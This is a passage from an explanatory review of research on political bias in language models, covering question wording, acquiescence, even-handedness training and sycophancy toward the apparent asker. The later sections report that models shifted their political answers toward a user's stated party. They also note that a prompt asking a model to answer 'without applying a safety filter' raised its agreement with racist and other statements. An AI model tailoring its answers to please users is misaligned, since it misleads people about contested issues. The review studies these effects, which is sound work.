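The fully written prompts may bias the results the other way, toward balanced answers. Claude was instructed to make the neutral prompts even-handed, and mentioning both sides in a question makes an answer that covers both more likely. One prompt asks what fair solution both Israelis and Palestinians could accept, and a model would be unlikely to pick a side in response. The true default is perhaps somewhere between the two sets of figures, and it may not be a single number, since real users ask in both ways.

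When the prompt took a side, GPT 5.4 mini adopted that side much more closely when writing essays than when asked for information or an opinion. Chalkidis therefore argues that writing tasks mostly measure whether a model follows instructions.

### The Swedish election study

The largest recent writing study is *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), conducted before the Swedish election of September 2026. It combined 107 policy proposals, most of them from Swedish voting-advice questionnaires, with 77 writing tasks and three framings. The researchers gave the prompts to six models in Swedish and collected 148,302 responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the responses, but the researchers had not yet finished checking its labels against human ones.

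No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals when the framing was neutral. This would be remarkable approval, since the proposals include leaving the EU, lowering income tax and making the rich pay more tax. The example given of a neutral prompt suggests an explanation, because "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro" is a request for the case in favour.

The averages fit this explanation. On a scale from −2 to 2, the five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. Bruinsma and colleagues treat these two proposals as politically opposite. The same five models also averaged above zero on banning burqas in public and on sending children to prison. A habit of writing the essay the prompt seems to call for would produce these results, unlike a left-leaning default stance.

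The comparison with political parties is weak for the same reason. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but no difference between parties was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Each party's position counts as 1 or 2 points on either side of zero, so a model that scored zero on everything would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. The models' actual average distances ranged from 1.45 to 1.92. Bruinsma says in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that the models often end up towards the middle of Swedish politics, but texts with no political position would end up there too.

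Differences between models are more reliable, because all six received the same prompts. Grok 4.3 scored lower than the other models on a third legal gender (−0.46) and higher on repealing the Gender Recognition Act (1.92). Both differences are in the conservative direction. A general tendency to approve of proposals cannot explain them, because it would have raised both scores. Grok was also more favourable than the others to requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants (1.22, compared with −0.03).

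GPT stood out for writing mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals, even though the prompts seem to have invited it to argue in favour. It could argue a side when told to. On average, it argued in favour in 83% of texts when the prompt said outright that a proposal was a good idea, and against in 98% when the prompt said it was a bad one.

### Questionnaire scores and a task that asks for no opinion

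None of these writing studies gave the same models a full questionnaire, so they cannot show whether models with more left-wing scores write more left-wing texts. Sakhawat and colleagues tested whether 26 models' scores on three political questionnaires predicted their errors in a task other than writing. Each model rated the political bias of 1,063 news articles on a seven-point scale, and the researchers compared its ratings with published ratings of the news outlets.

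None of the scores did so with statistical significance. For example, economic position on the Political Compass had no detectable relationship with errors on right-leaning articles (p = 0.86). The models also rated neutral articles as slightly left-leaning, whereas one might expect a left-wing reader to rate them as right-leaning.

This is fairly weak evidence that questionnaires and behaviour are unrelated. Twenty-six models are a small sample, and almost all were in the same quadrant of the compass. Scores that barely differ can't predict much, just as height predicts little about success within a professional basketball team. The link between cultural progressivism and errors on extreme articles had a p-value of 0.066, which a larger sample might have raised or lowered. A person can also be a committed socialist and still label newspapers accurately.

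### Training models not to take sides

Developers now train models to avoid stating political opinions, so a balanced answer may reflect that training. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company has used in training since early 2024. One trait, which covers topics such as abortion and gun control, includes the words "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". Another is to try to answer so that nobody could identify the model as liberal or conservative. During training, Anthropic rewards responses that come closer to these traits. Claude also receives instructions to be balanced at the start of conversations on Anthropic's website.

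OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets a similar target, which is for the model to discuss the issue fully without giving an opinion of its own. Its test has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each. A model loses marks for presenting a political opinion as its own, dismissing or amplifying the user's view, covering only one side when the user has not asked for that, or declining to engage without a good reason.

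By this measure the training works fairly well but not completely. On a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and it reports that the GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than their predecessors'. Responses were close to the target for neutral questions and further from it for emotionally charged ones. One of the most common failures was stating a personal opinion. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of responses in real use show any sign of bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is not very informative about political ones.

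Anthropic tests whether models give equally helpful treatment to both sides of a political topic. A grading model compares responses to 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite sides. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the responses, including its own, but GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time. The disagreements show that it is not obvious what counts as fair. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response was polite and neutral but failed to do what the user had asked.

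The scores have since risen close to the maximum. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic gave its three Claude 5.5 models 99% for even-handedness in October 2026. The site also ran its own 36 pairs of mirror prompts on two of the models, and an outside model judged 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed. With so few pairs, even a perfect result would be compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

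A model can score high on either company's test and still lean strongly when forced to choose. For example, it could write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax and never volunteer a view, yet tick "agree" every time a questionnaire made it choose. The companies' tests can therefore find almost no bias where the Political Compass finds a clear lean, without the two results contradicting each other.

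### No opinion, or an unstated one?

A model that declines to take sides might have no opinion, or it might have a stable disposition not to state one. Its disclaimer does little to show which is true. If a developer rewards a model for saying that it has no view on abortion, it will say so whether or not anything in it favours one side. The models that gave disclaimers in the 2024 study had also gone through post-training, and some of the disclaimers accompanied a one-sided argument.

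There is good evidence for a stable disposition to withhold opinions. In the Swedish study, GPT gave a balanced account unless the prompt clearly asked for one side, and it did so across dozens of issues and writing tasks. This is a conditional disposition in the sense defined earlier, but it determines only whether the model takes a side, not which side it would take. A model could behave this way with or without a political leaning.

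Forcing a choice is one way to look for a leaning. If a model has no preference, its answers should scatter or depend on trivial features of the prompt. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (October 2026) relayed a TechCrunch report on such a test. Convovo, a research and design studio, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American midterm races and added, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92%. GPT picked the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, so it was not simply following local opinion.

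Answers this lopsided are very unlikely to come from random choice. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That objection matters for voters, but less for whether the model has a leaning that it does not normally express. A better objection is that a single preference for one party would produce the whole result, so the 500 races should not be counted as 500 separate opinions. That preference could be slight, because even a small one can decide every forced choice if it is constant, as with the 51-to-49 split described earlier. The models also searched the web before answering. Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, so some of the preference may have come from the sources it found.

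A model can also make a consistent forced choice without holding an opinion. People who have to name a number between one and ten choose seven far more often than chance would predict, though they don't believe anything in particular about seven. A forced political answer would look more like an opinion if it were connected to the model's other behaviour. The IssueBench models, for instance, leaned the same way in essays as models usually do in questionnaires, although nobody had told them to take a side. The news-rating task showed no clear connection, even though a rule against stating opinions was unlikely to interfere with it. On present evidence, it seems likely that many models that decline to answer lean one way on some prominent issues, but it is much less certain that they do so on most of the statements in a questionnaire.

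Choosing which issues to stay out of is also political. GPT-4o-mini almost always wrote balanced texts about the ethics of abortion, but it consistently favoured gender-inclusive language, on which Americans are also divided. Anthropic's traits similarly include restraint on issues where reasonable people can disagree, and someone has to decide which issues those are. A voter who opposes gender-inclusive language would get an argument against their own view on that subject, despite getting both sides on abortion.

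## How much of an answer comes from the form of the question?

A model that agrees with a statement may favour what it proposes, or it may tend to agree with any statement. Researchers can separate these effects by also asking about the opposite statement. Suppose that a model agrees 80% of the time that the government should raise fuel tax, agrees 60% of the time that it should not, and otherwise disagrees. If the answers depended only on the model's stance, the two rates would add up to 100%. They add up to 140%, so part of the agreement does not come from the model's stance on fuel tax.

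If $a$ is the rate of agreement with the statement and $a'$ is the rate of agreement with its negation, then in percentage points:

$$\text{stance}=\frac{a-a'}{2}=\frac{80-60}{2}=10 \qquad\quad \text{acquiescence}=\frac{a+a'}{2}-50=70-50=20$$

The tendency to agree raises agreement with both the original statement and its negation from 50% to 70%. The model's support for a higher fuel tax then adds 10 points to agreement with the original and subtracts 10 from agreement with the negation. A researcher who used only the original would report that the model supports a higher tax 80% of the time, while one who used only the negation would report that it opposes a higher tax 60% of the time. Averaging support across the two versions gives 60%.

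The formula assumes that the two statements are exact opposites, which are harder to write than one might expect. Someone can consistently reject both "abortion should always be legal" and "abortion should never be legal", and the formula would count that as a tendency to disagree.

### What a tendency to agree does to a political score

Acquiescence distorts scores more on some questionnaires than on others. On the Political Compass, agreement counts as left-wing on nine of the economic statements and right-wing on the other nine, according to the scoring weights that Debevc and colleagues recovered. A general tendency to agree therefore mostly cancels out in the economic score. On the social statements, agreement counts towards one side on 31 and towards the other on only 12. Giving the same strong answer to every statement produces an economic score of about zero but a social score 4.36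 points from the centre.

A model with no stance on anything and the 20 points of acquiescence from the example above would agree with 70% of statements and disagree with 30%. If it always chose the "strongly" options, its social score would be about 1.7 points from the centre (0.4 × 4.36), which a researcher could easily mistake for a mild political lean.

Voting-advice questionnaires have a similar problem, because a model that tends to agree with any statement would look left-leaning. Ceron and colleagues found that a simulated respondent who agreed with everything matched left-wing and centrist parties better than right-wing ones, since the right-wing parties in their data rejected more of the proposals. They then separated the statements each model accepted from those it rejected, and the models were closer to left-wing parties on both. The rejections of Llama 2 70B, the largest open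 model they tested, matched left-wing parties on 10% of statements and right-wing parties on about 2.5%. A tendency to agree cannot produce rejections, so it does not explain the whole lean.

A question's wording can also invite agreement. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, reworded yes-or-no questions in four ways. Many models answered yes more often when the question contained an agreement-seeking phrase. The models were especially inconsistent when the researchers replaced a word with its antonym, which should have reversed the answer. Some of these tendencies were present before post-training, so developers' efforts to make models agreeable are probably not the only cause.

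### Yes-no bias in recent models

If a model answers "no" both to "do you approve?" and to "do you oppose?", it may tend to reject whatever the question proposes, to choose the word "no" regardless of its meaning, or to choose the second option, which is usually "no". In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) describes a way to separate these explanations. The experiment tested ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person for the greater good. Some models were run with different amounts of reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations and about 1.35 million answers.

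Huang's measure of bias compares how often a model endorses the same course of action when endorsing it requires a "yes" and when it requires a "no". The fuel-tax model above supports the tax 80% of the time when support requires "agree" and 40% of the time when it requires "disagree", so its bias would be 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. This gap is twice the 20 points of acquiescence because acquiescence raises the first figure and lowers the second.

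Huang then reversed the order of the options. A pull towards a place on the page changes direction when the order changes, whereas a pull towards a word does not. If $d_{\text{yes first}}$ and $d_{\text{no first}}$ are the biases under the two orders, then:

$$b_{\text{word}}=\frac{d_{\text{yes first}}+d_{\text{no first}}}{2} \qquad\quad b_{\text{position}}=\frac{d_{\text{yes first}}-d_{\text{no first}}}{2}$$

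Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first, meaning it answered "no" to nearly everything. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a preference for the second option accounted for −0.21. The model would therefore have seemed morally strict if asked only whether it approved of something, and permissive if asked only whether it opposed the same thing.

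To separate a bias towards the word "yes" from a bias towards affirming, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which answer. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning then preferred the affirmative answer by 0.42, whatever its label and position. Yet its bias on ordinary yes-no questions was only −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. This could happen if the model leaned towards affirming but away from the word "yes", because the two biases would cancel out when "yes" was the affirmative answer. Asking a question and its reverse, as in the fuel-tax example, would not have revealed the preference for affirmative answers.

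Turning on reasoning reduced some of these biases. It moved Sonnet 4.5's bias 0.70 closer to zero and lowered Luna's preference for affirmative answers from 0.42 to 0.22, although Luna's overall bias stayed at about −0.08. The newest models were not consistently the least biased.

Huang nevertheless found that the models' moral judgments were fairly stable. Each model also rated the two courses of action in each dilemma on numerical scales, in 24 versions that differed in wording, range and direction. Its resulting stances varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. The models also stated their decisions in free text, which a separate model classified. These decisions correlated with the ratings at a median of 0.87, and equally strongly with the yes-no answers once Huang had balanced out the form of the question. In a 2024 study, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B showed much less agreement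 between formats, but that study compared free text with multiple-choice answers whose format it had not balanced, so part of the difference may come from the method rather than the models.

It is unclear how far this carries over to politics. The dilemmas are well known and probably appear in the training data. The models also chose an option in 97.5% of their free-text answers, but developers train the same models to avoid taking sides on abortion or gun control, so a political version would probably get many more refusals.

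### Why the form matters most when a model is undecided

The same bias can have a large effect on one statement and almost none on another. Huang describes this with a logistic curve:

$$p_{\pm}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\pm m)/s}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's stance as measured by the ratings, $m$ is the push from the form of the question, and $s$ sets how sharply the answers switch from one side to the other. The plus sign applies when the form favours endorsing the action, and the minus sign when it doesn't. If $m$ and $s$ are both 0.2, an undecided model ($\theta=0$) will endorse the action 73% of the time under one form and 27% under the other. With a strong stance of 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%. The gap between the two forms shrinks from 46 points to 4, even though the push is the same.

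If a questionnaire is full of statements on which a model has a strong view, the model will appear unaffected by the form of the question. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning faced a harder test because it was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, yet the choice between "yes" and "no" had almost no effect. Gemini 3 Flash also showed little overall bias, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and Huang's fit suggests that it had two large biases in opposite directions.

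If political answers behave the same way, a model could have firm stances on some statements in a questionnaire while the form of the question determines its answers to others. A single figure for the model's sensitivity to wording would then mostly reflect how many statements of each kind the questionnaire contains.

### Rating scales and option labels

Most opinion surveys use Likert scales, which offer graded answers such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Researchers can reword these scales, change the number of steps or reverse their order without changing the question. In *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 1,235 opinion questions from Santurkar and colleagues' set and gave each one five reworded scales and six orderings of the options. They tested eight open-weight models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training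 that teaches a model to follow instructions.

Before tuning, the models were very inconsistent and sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question. Tuning cut the variance of their answers by about half. This supports treating a model's default stance as a product of post-training, since a model that has only been pretrained may not answer consistently enough to have one. When the options came in random order, removing their letter labels made the tuned models' answers more consistent, probably because a letter gives the model something to respond to besides the option's content.

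Format also affects models' answers outside surveys. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) had models judge different versions of a cover letter as an indirect way of measuring their preferences. It reported that the preferences varied greatly with changes unrelated to the letters, such as whether the models compared two letters or rated them one at a time. Researchers therefore still need to vary the format when they replace a questionnaire with a more realistic task.

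### Early comparisons with people

People are not perfectly consistent either, so it is useful to know how they do on the same tests. For their reliability tests, Ceron and colleagues gave six students 50 of their 239 voting-advice statements, along with a paraphrase, a negation and a semantic opposite of each. They measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

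Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs that got the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A perfectly consistent respondent would score 1 on paraphrases. The ideal score on negations and opposites is −1, because the answer should flip every time.

| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
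| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |

Llama 2 70B was as consistent as the students on paraphrases but much less consistent on negations. If agreement and disagreement were equally common, its score of −0.36 would mean that it reversed its answer to 68% of negated statements, compared with about 85% for the students. The true percentages will differ somewhat, because most of the models agreed more often than they disagreed.

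The gap between the two tests matters because most robustness checks rely on paraphrases. A model that agreed with everything would give the same answer to every paraphrase, under every order of the options and in all 30 samples, without having a stance on any of the statements. Only the negations and opposites would reveal this. But failing on negations doesn't prove that a model has no stance, since it may have misread the "not". Even the students reversed their answers less often than they should have, though six students are a small comparison group.

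In other early work, Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether models have the same biases as people, using pairs of questions known to produce different answers in human surveys. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) summarises their results: models did not show human-like biases, including acquiescence (the tendency to agree), and they reacted to wording changes that do not affect people. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that models say yes more often when a question seeks agreement, since a model may agree too often but in different situations from people. Pollsters' corrections for human respondents therefore may not work on models.

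### When balancing the options leaves almost nothing

The most pessimistic result comes from *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). The researchers gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a demographic survey by the US Census Bureau, and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter. Every model was substantially biased towards the letter A, measured as the probability of choosing A minus the probability an unbiased model would give it. The bias remained when A was not the first option, so the letter itself caused part of it.

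The researchers then put the options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders, and averaged the results. For base models, which have only been pretrained, the averaged probabilities were close to equal across the options. The researchers measured this with normalised entropy, which is 1 when all options are equally likely and 0 when one option is certain. A 90-to-10 split between two options has an entropy of 0.47. The American population's entropy varied widely between questions, because about half of respondents are women, for example, but very few people gave birth in the past year. The base models' entropy stayed near 1 on every question.

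A model whose answers are spread almost evenly across the options will look most similar to whichever group has the most evenly divided answers, whatever that group's politics. This offers a different explanation for some earlier findings about which groups models resemble. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that it accounted for the models' resemblance to different groups on other surveys too, including some used in earlier studies.

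The census questions are a poor test of opinions, though, because they ask for facts such as sex, health insurance and income, which a language model doesn't have. Giving "male" and "female" equal probability is arguably the right answer for a model that is neither. Equal probabilities on a question about the death penalty would be more worrying. The entropy of instruction-tuned models' answers also varied more from question to question, and these are the models people talk to. The study shows that the order of the options can produce an apparent opinion where there is none, but it doesn't show that models have no opinions once the order is balanced.

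### Three hundred versions of the Political Compass

In September 2026, Debevc and colleagues varied many of these features at once in the Political Compass Test. They gave it to four Gemma 3 models from Google and four Qwen 3 models from Alibaba, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). They used 14 languages and changed the introductory note, the wording of the instruction, and the symbols and order of the options. They also tested three levels of quantization, which makes a model smaller by storing its parameters less precisely.

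With persona prompts included, there were 134,400 possible combinations, far too many to run for every model. The researchers therefore drew 300 configurations for each model and condition by Latin hypercube sampling, which makes the settings of each feature appear about equally often. Each language, for example, appeared about 21 times. For each configuration, they recorded the model's probabilities for the four answers to each of the 62 statements, rather than one printed answer.

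They then used the law of total variance to divide the variation in a score $C$ into two parts, where $s$ is the configuration:

$$\text{Var}(C)=\underbrace{E_s\big[\text{Var}(C\mid s)\big]}_{\text{variation within a prompt}}+\underbrace{\text{Var}_s\big(E[C\mid s]\big)}_{\text{variation between prompts}}$$

The first term is how uncertain the model is when the prompt stays the same, averaged over all prompts. The second is how much its average score changes from prompt to prompt. Debevc and colleagues split the second term into a share for each feature, such as language, and a remainder.

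In a small example with one statement, agreement scores +1 and disagreement −1. Under one wording the model agrees 80% of the time, so its average score is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. Under another it agrees 40% of the time, so the average is −0.2 and the variance is 0.96. The variation within prompts is the average of the two variances, 0.80. The two average scores each lie 0.4 from their midpoint of 0.2, so the variation between prompts is 0.4², or 0.16.

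If the researcher uses greedy decoding (temperature zero), which always takes the most probable answer, the model always agrees under one wording and always disagrees under the other.

| Method | Variation within prompts | Variation between prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the probabilities | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Greedy decoding | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With greedy decoding, a model always gives the same answer to the same wording, but the uncertainty remains as variation between wordings, which a researcher who uses only one prompt cannot see. In the four largest models Debevc and colleagues tested, lowering the temperature left the total variation roughly unchanged and made the scores more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. The effect was much stronger in the Qwen models than in the Gemma models.

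In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický tested models on the World Values Survey in three languages. The choice between greedy decoding and sampling significantly affected how human-like the models looked, as did the choice between direct answers and written reasoning. Results from studies with different sampling methods are therefore difficult to compare.

A single run can also be misleading because the test has so few economic statements. Random answers give an economic score with a standard deviation of about two points (a variance of 3.91), so roughly three in ten random respondents would land more than two points left or right of centre. The social score is less noisy, with a standard deviation of about 1.2.

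### Does a score near the centre mean a moderate model?

The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre of the compass and stayed there when the prompt told it to answer as a libertarian, an authoritarian, a left-winger or a right-winger. A committed centrist would also score near the centre, but could presumably play a different role. Debevc and colleagues therefore looked at the individual answers.

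The researchers measured directional agreement, the share of statements on which the model's most probable answer moves the score towards the libertarian left. They chose that direction in advance because earlier studies had found that models lean that way. Agreeing with the social statements moves the score one way more often than the other, but the researchers corrected for this, so a model that ignores what the statements say will score 0.50 even if it always agrees.

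| Model | Economic statements | Social statements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Gemma 3 1B was exactly at chance, even though it picked a "strongly" option on nearly 80% of the statements, because its strong answers had no consistent political direction and cancelled out. When the prompt told Gemma 3 27B to be a centrist, it chose a "strongly" option on at most about a quarter of statements, but 64% of its economic answers and 71% of its social ones still leaned libertarian-left. Both patterns produce a score closer to the centre than a strong partisan's answers would, but only Gemma 3 27B was responding to the politics of the statements.

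The question-form hypothesis seems right for the smallest model, whose answers contain no detectable political content, but it fits the larger models much less well. Their political lean persisted across 300 changes in the form of the question and after a correction for acquiescence. In both model families, larger models also leaned more consistently.

A score of 0.70 leaves it unclear how a model responds to any particular statement. A model would score 0.70 if it had fixed but mixed views, always giving the left-libertarian answer to seven statements in ten and the opposite answer to the other three. It would also score 0.70 if it had only a weak general lean, giving the left-libertarian answer to every statement 70% of the time. Debevc and colleagues report averages across statements, which cannot distinguish between these cases. Ceron and colleagues' method can, at least for the older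 models they used, because it tests each statement separately.

### Languages, roles and written answers

Changing the language of the test typically moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, which made language one of the most influential features. But the scores followed no obvious cultural pattern, and languages with a lot of training data, such as French and German, moved them about as much as Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian. A model told to be left-libertarian stayed nearer that corner than the opposite one in every language. Debevc and colleagues conclude that the models apply roughly the same politics everywhere and that translation shifts the results slightly. This is plausible, but the language of a question is also a clue about where the asker lives. Testing several countries that share a language would help to separate the effect of language from the effect of location.

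Instructions to play a political role had a much larger effect than language. Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 by default, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire capitalism and −7.42 as a Marxist, a range of more than 14 points, compared with less than one for language. The model could not have moved this far in the requested direction unless its answers depended heavily on the content of the statements. Its scores in the Marxist role also varied little across configurations, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points.

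One role, the authoritarian left-winger, did not work. When prompted to take it on, the seven models other than Gemma 3 1B gave left-wing answers to 74% of the economic statements on average, but authoritarian answers to only 48% of the social ones. Explicit refusals do not explain this, since the researchers found them in fewer than 0.1% of the texts they checked. In one of the checked texts, Gemma 3 27B argued against "an eye for an eye" and in favour of rehabilitating offenders and tackling the conditions that lead people to break the law. This is a reasonable left-wing argument, but the test scores it as libertarian. Either the models have trouble combining the two halves of the role, or the Political Compass defines too narrowly what an authoritarian left-winger would say.

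The roles had much less effect in a hate-speech test than on the questionnaire. In this test, Debevc and colleagues had the models judge whether a text attacked a particular group. Changing the role or its wording moved the average predicted probability of hate speech by at most about 0.13. A large shift on the compass therefore need not mean a large shift in other politically sensitive tasks.

Letting a model write before it chose an option also changed its score. With reasoning on, the Qwen models scored 0.33 points further left on the economic axis than in ordinary chat, and their scores varied less from prompt to prompt. Because the average moved as well as the spread, these results don't show that reasoning gives a more accurate reading of the same opinion. The two modes also used different sampling settings, which may account for some of the difference.

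Some prompts moved scores by encouraging agreement. One introductory note contained an instruction to accept the premise of each statement "without applying a safety filter". In the chat version of the test, this moved the social scores of all 12 model variants in the authoritarian direction, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. The statements with the largest increases in agreement included ones about racial superiority, the efficiency of one-party states and astrology. Astrology has little to do with authoritarianism, so much of the shift looks like a general tendency to agree, which counted as authoritarian in the scoring.

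### What averaging cannot remove

Averaging over many prompts greatly reduces errors that vary from one prompt to the next. If scores vary between configurations with a standard deviation of one point, the average over 300 configurations has a standard error of about 0.06 points. Debevc and colleagues also presented the options and their symbols in both forward and reverse order, so a preference for the first option or for a particular letter should mostly cancel out.

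Even a precise average depends on which prompts the researchers chose. Only about one in 14 of their prompts was in English, and half included an introductory note about the test. A mixture chosen to reflect what English-speaking users see might give a different score. No set of prompts is neutral, but an average over a sample of real conversations would at least have a clear meaning.

Averaging does not remove errors that all the prompts share. All 300 configurations used the same 62 statements and made the model choose between four options. None negated a statement, so acquiescence can still distort the social scores, although the researchers corrected for it when calculating directional agreement. Averaging in human surveys has the same limit.

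The models were also small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters. Each family had only four sizes, so consistency may not keep rising with size. Results from more capable models are mixed. In Sakhawat and colleagues' study, the opening question made little difference to the total scores. But every configuration of the recent models that Huang tested had at least one measurable bias from the form of the question, and in some configurations the bias was large enough to reverse an answer when the model was nearly undecided.

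## Does the answer depend on who seems to be asking?

People sometimes adjust their answers to suit the person asking, which survey researchers call an interviewer effect. For example, a 1988 study by Anderson, Silver and Abramson examined how the interviewer's race affected Black Americans' answers to questions about race. A prompt may also give a language model clues about who is asking, such as a stated party, a loaded phrase or the language of the question.

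Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what the user seems to think or want. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) traces it to post-training, because human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them and developers train models to produce the answers raters prefer. If models do this on political questions, a questionnaire score depends partly on who the researcher appears to be.

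### Changing only the asker

Törnberg and Schimmel tested six models in April 2026: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types, and 1,540 Pew poll questions. When the prompt contained nothing about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three.

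The researchers then repeated the two quizzes and the 500 poll questions that divide Democrats and Republicans most, adding a sentence about the asker before each question without changing the question or its answer options. One version was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another said "progressive Democrat" instead. Across both rounds they collected 30,990 responses.

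For each poll question, the researchers checked whether a model's answer was closer to the answers of real Democrats or real Republicans. On the 30 most partisan questions, they also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| Asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (range over six models) | Model thought the asker wanted the Democratic answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
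| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| No information | 70–77% | 75% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative cue lowered the share of answers closer to Democrats by 28 to 62 percentage points, and every model ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass, five of the six models moved to the right of centre, while GPT-4o stayed to the left, going from −1.12 to −0.50 on a scale from −2 to 2. Weaker cues, such as the asker claiming to work for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had smaller effects in the same directions. These results are very hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that models have a fixed stance on each statement.

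Törnberg and Schimmel also report that the conservative cue had about eight times the effect of the progressive one. This ratio compares average changes in the distance between the models' answers and each party's, which were 0.081 for the conservative cue and 0.010 for the progressive cue on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio is less reliable than it looks because the progressive cue's effect is so close to zero that small changes in it change the ratio a lot. When the researchers averaged four runs instead of using one, that effect fell to zero.

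The asymmetry is smaller when measured in shares of questions. The conservative cue moved the models by 28 to 62 points, and the progressive cue moved them by 10 to 17. The models also had much less room to move left. A model that sides with Democrats on 75% of questions can move at most 25 points to the left but 75 to the right. The progressive cue moved the models about half as far as they could go, and the conservative cue about 40% to 80% as far. So the asymmetry probably reflects where the models start more than any special deference to conservatives, and Törnberg and Schimmel give a similar explanation.

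### Is the default lean meant for a researcher?

Törnberg and Schimmel also conclude that the left-leaning default is itself partly sycophancy. On this view, a model given a bare multiple-choice question answers as it would for a researcher, whom it treats as left-leaning. The main evidence is the 75% figure in the table. They also asked the models to describe the likely asker, and 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or similar figure.

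But a model that has no information about the asker may predict that the asker wants the answer it would have given anyway. The 75% would then result from the model's lean rather than cause it. The models' descriptions of the asker support this explanation. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), they placed the default asker at 3.9 on average, almost exactly the midpoint. Accommodation to someone the models rated as a moderate would not easily explain a strong left lean.

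When the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, the share of answers closer to Democrats stayed within five points of the default for every model. Törnberg and Schimmel use this result to show that adding a sentence about the asker doesn't move the answers by itself. The result doesn't show why the default leans left, because we would expect it both if models already assume that a researcher is asking and if they have a stable default that they give to anyone who isn't obviously conservative.

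Separating these explanations requires an asker who isn't a researcher, which Törnberg and Schimmel tried on a small scale. On the 30 most partisan questions, the asker claimed to be an ordinary American, a student with civics homework or a retiree with a mailed survey. The answers moved away from Democrats by 0.035 for the ordinary American and 0.032 for the retiree, and not at all for the student. The conservative cue moved them by 0.469 on the same questions. If the lean were mostly a response to a presumed researcher, it should have shrunk noticeably when the asker was a retiree.

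GPT-5 was the one partial exception. Its answers moved by 0.143 for the ordinary American, over a fifth of the conservative cue's effect on that model, so some of its default lean may be an accommodation to an imagined researcher. For the other five models, a stable default fits the data at least as well as accommodation does. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that they have not shown the lean would disappear under a neutral prompt, and that it is hard to say what would count as neutral.

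### Information about the asker, or a request to play a part?

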